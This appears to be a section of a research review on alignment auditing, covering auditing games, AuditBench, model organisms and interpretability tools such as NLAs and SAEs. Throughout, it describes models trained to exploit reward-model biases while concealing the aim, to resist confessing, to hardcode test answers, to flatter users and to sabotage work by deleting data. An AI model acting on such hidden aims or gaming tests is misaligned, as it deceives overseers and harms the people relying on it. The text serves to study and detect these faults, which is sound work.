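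> Early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English prompts in another language, probably because some finetuning examples pair a translated prompt with an untranslated response. This claim covers only those checkpoints, not the released model. In all five transcripts, activation descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the switch, but every transcript contained a switch, so the overall frequency is unknown. A search of the training data found such examples. In the Russian case, the model still switched after "champagne" replaced "vodka" in the prompt, so the switch did not depend on that word. The examples may not be the cause, in which case a checkpoint trained without them would switch just as often. The data team should correct the examples now, retrain from a checkpoint that predates them, and compare how often the old and new versions switch on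 the same 10,000 randomly chosen English prompts.

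## Do these tools help auditors find real problems?

The language-switching case shows that activation descriptions can lead auditors to a fault and its cause. It doesn't show how often they do, because nobody knows which faults the auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 missed. To measure this, researchers train a fault into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and count how often they find it. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

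The results so far are mixed. NLAs helped an auditing agent (a language model with tools and instructions to investigate another model) win a game it otherwise almost always lost. SAEs have rarely helped such agents. In the largest test, the most successful tools didn't read activations.

### The 2025 auditing game

The version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits supposed biases in its reward model is a model organism that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe its two stages of training. First, the model learned from synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which was said to have found that all reward models share 52 preferences. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a preference against telling users to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act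 on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor has to find the single aim behind these behaviors, which is to get high scores from the reward model.

Anthropic has since replicated the model on Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic considers the model a useful test because it seems to have adopted the aim itself and withstands attempts to expose it through conversation alone.

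In the original game, four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them identified the aim. The fourth could only query the model through its API and had no access to its weights, training data or SAEs. The other three could use SAEs along with other techniques, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits teams with identifying the aim by inspecting active features.

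This is encouraging, but only three teams had that access, so even though all three won, the true success rate for such teams could plausibly be as low as about 30%. The losing team also lacked the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs added.

### Agents in place of human auditors

A larger trial with people would be hard to run because expert auditors are scarce and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. If a tool raised the share of successful audits from 35% to 55%, researchers would need roughly 95 audits with the tool and 95 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

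In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can restart an audit from scratch as often as researchers like. Their investigator agent could talk to the target model, analyse training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the target recommended bottled water too often, then tested the hypothesis and confirmed it.

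The agent won the 2025 game 13% of the time under what the researchers call realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Repetition alone should produce some gain. If ten independent runs each had a 13% chance of winning, at least one would win 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

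Both figures may be too high, because Bricken and colleagues developed the agent on the same game they used to test it. They also warn that agents sometimes fail in ways people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation. A tool that helps an agent might therefore not help a person, and vice versa.

### Did the SAE only help to search the training data?

Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. But the SAE's contribution depended on the data it was trained on. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained on data without those documents.

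The SAE may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search the training data. An SAE trained on many documents about reward-model bias can learn a feature for that subject. An agent that looks up the feature's example texts may then be reading those documents, which it could have found more simply by searching for "reward model".

A real fault may leave no such documents. The data responsible might be extremely rare, or the model might have combined hints from many texts, none of which describes the fault. In either case, an SAE might have no feature for the concept. A better test would check whether an agent can find the aim in the model's activations without help from the documents that created it.

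### The NLA test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test in 2026. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that didn't include the Oxford documents. They then gave the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, different combinations of tools for talking to the target, reading NLA descriptions, reading SAE features and searching training data. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original game.

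Each run ended with a report, which Claude Opus 4.6 graded against a fixed rubric. A report counted as a win if it showed that the target had learned of its reward model's biases as a documented phenomenon. Listing odd habits was not enough. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until Claude's grades matched theirs, so those reports can't serve as an independent check of the grader. They also added a clause giving credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier rubric by Bricken and colleagues had given it too little weight.

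The table combines the win rates that Anthropic published with the researchers' account of the other conditions.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining data only | No gain | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Wins rose | No reliable gain |

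In a typical case where the agent succeeded without training data, it first got the target to add chocolate to a recipe. It then applied the NLA across the response and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. With the SAE, the agent could find a habit but not the reason for it, because the SAE had features only for individual biases.

A simple search almost immediately found the Oxford documents, which are in the middle row of the table. Agents did worse with all the training data than with the pretraining data alone. They seemed to assume the fault came from later training and mostly searched there. When they had only the pretraining data, the NLA was almost a distraction.

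The first row is the best evidence so far that activation descriptions can help an auditor find a hidden aim. But the agent with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time, and Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found. It mainly helped the agent connect a habit to its cause, so it might have been of little use to an auditor trying to list a model's harmful behaviours.

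The choice of layer gave the NLA an advantage that a real auditor might not have. The researchers trained it at a layer just before the midpoint, where earlier work on this model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs missed this bias at a later layer. The researchers used that later depth for their general evaluations of NLAs on three Claude models, so an auditor who followed their example would have missed the evidence that won this game.

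The amount of training also matters. On nine test prompts, terms related to the hidden aim generally became more common as NLA training continued, but they spiked about halfway through for reasons the researchers don't understand. So an auditor can't assume the last version of an NLA is the best one for a particular concern.

The verbalizer also started as a copy of the target, so its weights contained whatever the target had learned from the Oxford documents. When it received an activation about chocolate, it might have added details of the study from its own weights. The description would still be a useful clue, because the verbalizer got that knowledge from the target, but it would be weaker evidence that the target's activations represented its reward model when it wrote the recipe.

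### AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

A single model organism can't show whether a tool works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in many conversations. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising everything Anthropic researchers write, appear only in particular contexts.

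There are four models for each behaviour, because the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess:

- They planted the behaviour with 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or with 40,000 synthetic documents that described PRISM-4 behaving that way.
- They taught concealment by giving the model evasive answers to copy, or by also penalizing answers in which it confessed. The second method, known as KTO, produced models that confessed less often.

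The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran each of 13 tool configurations 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Successful runs |
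|---|---|
| Text completion, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

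The top three tools use only the target's text. Text completion gives the target a raw fragment to continue, without the usual chat format. Prefilling makes the target begin its answer with chosen words. In the successful versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and collects all the responses for the agent to read.

Neither SAEs nor the logit lens, which reads an intermediate activation as a list of likely next words, gave much benefit on any type of target. Activation oracles and a form of steering based on confessions did better, each beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

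Whether tools that use activations helped depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. On models trained with documents and the weaker concealment method, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When conversations replaced the documents, the rate stayed at about 34%. On the KTO models, the agent's success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

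The leading tool's 58.0% success rate also depends heavily on how the models were trained. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained with documents, which implies only about 31% on those trained with conversations. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own fault may well produce another such document when asked to continue a text. A model with a fault that nobody planted wouldn't have been trained on such documents, so this tool probably won't do as well in practice.

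The scoring is generous too, because a run can succeed with nine wrong guesses. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, are common complaints about language models, so an agent might guess them without evidence. Running the same agent on the unmodified Llama would show how often at least one of ten guesses is right by luck. The score also doesn't count the time an auditor would spend checking wrong guesses.

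### How AuditBench reduced its SAE output

AuditBench faced the same problem as any auditor with too many descriptions to read. The researchers ran each target on 50 fixed prompts and used Goodfire's SAE for layer 50, with its existing catalogue. They then reduced the output in three steps:

1. At each token, keep the 50 most active features.
2. Have Claude Haiku 4.5 discard features whose descriptions are low-level or syntactic.
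3. Have the same model score how well the remaining features at each token fit a common theme, and drop every token that scores below 0.4.

If the prompts averaged 40 tokens each, the first step alone would leave 100,000 entries, far too many for the agent to read.

The researchers chose the threshold by trying eleven values from 0 to 1 on 12 of the models. For each value, they measured how often another model, which had been told the hidden behaviour, rated the remaining features as strong evidence of it. Lower thresholds let in too much noise, and higher ones removed too many tokens.

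These steps are reasonable ways to shorten a list, but they could remove evidence. The second carries the same risk as Patel and colleagues' rule against grammatical groups. The third would drop a token where one feature about deception was active among 20 unrelated ones, because those features share no theme.

Ranking features by activation also favours those that activate strongly in any version of Llama. Ranking them by how much their activation rose compared with the original model might have revealed more. The agent couldn't choose the prompts either, so it couldn't see which features became active when it asked about Russia or AI regulation. The poor SAE results are therefore evidence against this way of reducing the output, but much weaker evidence about clustering, targeted search or comparison with a baseline.

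The SAE did help in one case. Some of the models express scepticism about AI regulation when a user mentions specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. With the SAE, the agent saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs.

A difference that large would occur by chance in roughly 1.5% of comparisons, so one such result among 56 models would not be surprising, although the agent's questions suggest that the features guided the agent. This model was also one of the 12 that the researchers used to choose the threshold. Other tools did better on this model, with 14 successes for activation oracles and 15 each for text completion and prefilling with generated prompts.

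### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output without running an agent investigation. Haiku 4.5 read the output in a single prompt and made ten guesses. Some tools did well on this test but didn't improve the agent's results in investigations, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent may not use the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. The agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviours that text completion with generated prompts reliably revealed. It also used prefilling badly, often making the target begin with words the target would probably have chosen anyway.

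Noise can distract the agent from methods that work. On models that withhold information from users who might harm animals, the agent found the behaviour in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 of 64 when it also had Petri's summaries. When the agent read the summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised with chat alone. The summaries did help the agent find another behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which it found 41 times with them and 17 times without. Steering towards honesty was more harmful, because it made targets admit to faults they didn't have.

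The agent may also see relevant evidence without forming the right hypothesis. Some models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into their code. For these models, the SAE produced a relevant feature, described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't check for this kind of cheating. Another model's hidden behaviour was to grow more enthusiastic over a conversation. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent interpreted it as an attempt to please the user.

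Running a tool automatically would help with the first failure. The agent could address the second by investigating on its own before reading any summaries. The third is harder, because recognising that a feature fits a known fault is much easier than working out the fault from the feature. An auditor could ask for several explanations of each suspicious feature, along with a prompt whose output would distinguish between them.

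The researchers acknowledge that a better investigator might also narrow the gap. Haiku 4.5 was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and much more capable agents were available by late 2026. These might write their own varied prompts, which would reduce the advantage of the top three tools. They could also get more information from noisy SAE features. AuditBench didn't include NLAs, and the NLA test used a different investigator and target, so the two sets of results don't show whether an NLA would beat the best text-based tools.

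### Are planted faults easier to find?

Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave obvious traces in its activations, so tools might do better on model organisms than on models whose faults arose naturally. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of training in a behaviour matters. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often.

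The most realistic method mixed the quirk into direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the original stages of the model's training, which teaches it to prefer one answer over another. The researchers also trained 96 fresh "student" models on answers from models that had the quirk. They then tested whether an investigator could name the quirk from an activation oracle's answers about unrelated prompts.

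| How the model acquired the quirk | Average accuracy with an activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, mixed into the original DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Student of a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a model trained with DPO | 5.6% |

These differences are large for models that behave so similarly, and they suggest that a tool's success on an ordinary model organism may overstate its success on a real fault. The ranking of the training methods also varied across quirks, tools and base models, so a benchmark built with one method could favour the wrong tool. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The best results generally came from comparing a model with its original version, which real auditors may not have.

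The evidence is limited because the models had only about a billion weights and a liking for Italian food is a poor stand-in for deception. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated training data lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times, so it doesn't reliably make a quirk harder to find.

Training a fault into a model can also make the fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that narrow training often damages a model in ways that affect the audit. They examined 80 published models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Some could no longer explain their decisions. One gave no reasons when asked, because its training had rewarded only a yes or a no.

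The researchers retrained all 80 models with DPO, which restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens improved most at recovering the hidden rule in the models whose general knowledge and conversation improved most. Across 19 of the models with harmless quirks, success with the logit lens correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. Those models had different quirks, which might explain part of the correlation.

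This complicates the objection that planted faults are too easy to find. The fault in a realistic model could be more deeply hidden, yet the model could still be easier to read because it is less damaged. Damage also occurred in AuditBench, where an error in the training data made some KTO models write the user's next message as well as their own. The researchers found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they first sampled, then corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

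Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest limiting the damage by blending the trained model with the original:

*W* = (1 − *q*) × *W*₀ + *q* × *W*₁

Here *W*₀ is the original weights, *W*₁ is the weights after the fault is planted, and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. A lower *q* preserves more of the original model but weakens the fault. Researchers could choose the lowest *q* at which the fault still appears often enough to test.

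Auditors therefore can't treat success rates on model organisms as the chance of catching a real fault. Comparisons between tools are more useful, provided one tool's advantage holds across several ways of planting the fault. No tool in AuditBench met that standard. On the KTO models trained with conversations, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points.

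### What is known about human auditors

The closest evidence on human auditors comes from a January 2026 experiment at Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless models for comparison. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, a summary and scores for each one, and an overall report. One researcher, who knew only that some of the models might be saboteurs, had two hours to judge all five.

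The researcher classified every model correctly, assigning each saboteur a probability of sabotage above 97% and each harmless model one below 50%. The overall reports and average scores would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. The summaries of individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the evidence disappeared when the software combined thousands of them. The researcher recovered it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

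This suggests that when activation descriptions are summarized in layers, a correct description at the bottom may never reach the report at the top. It also supports reading the most suspicious individual items as well as the summary. But the experiment involved only one expert auditor, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. One mentioned a "hidden goal" in its written reasoning. The summaries also covered what the models wrote and did, not their activations.

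No published controlled experiment appears to have tested whether grouped or summarized activation descriptions help people find a hidden fault. In the 2025 game, the only human team without SAEs also lacked the model's weights and training data, so comparing it with the other teams doesn't isolate the effect of SAEs. The blue team in the sandbagging game didn't use SAEs. All the measured gains from adding an NLA or an SAE to an auditor's other tools come from tests where the auditor was an AI agent.

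Researchers could run the missing experiment with the AuditBench models. Half the auditors would get clustered descriptions and the transcripts behind them, while the other half would spend the same number of hours on the transcripts alone. Including some unmodified models would show how often the descriptions lead auditors to report faults that don't exist. The sessions would also have to be long enough for alert fatigue to affect the results.
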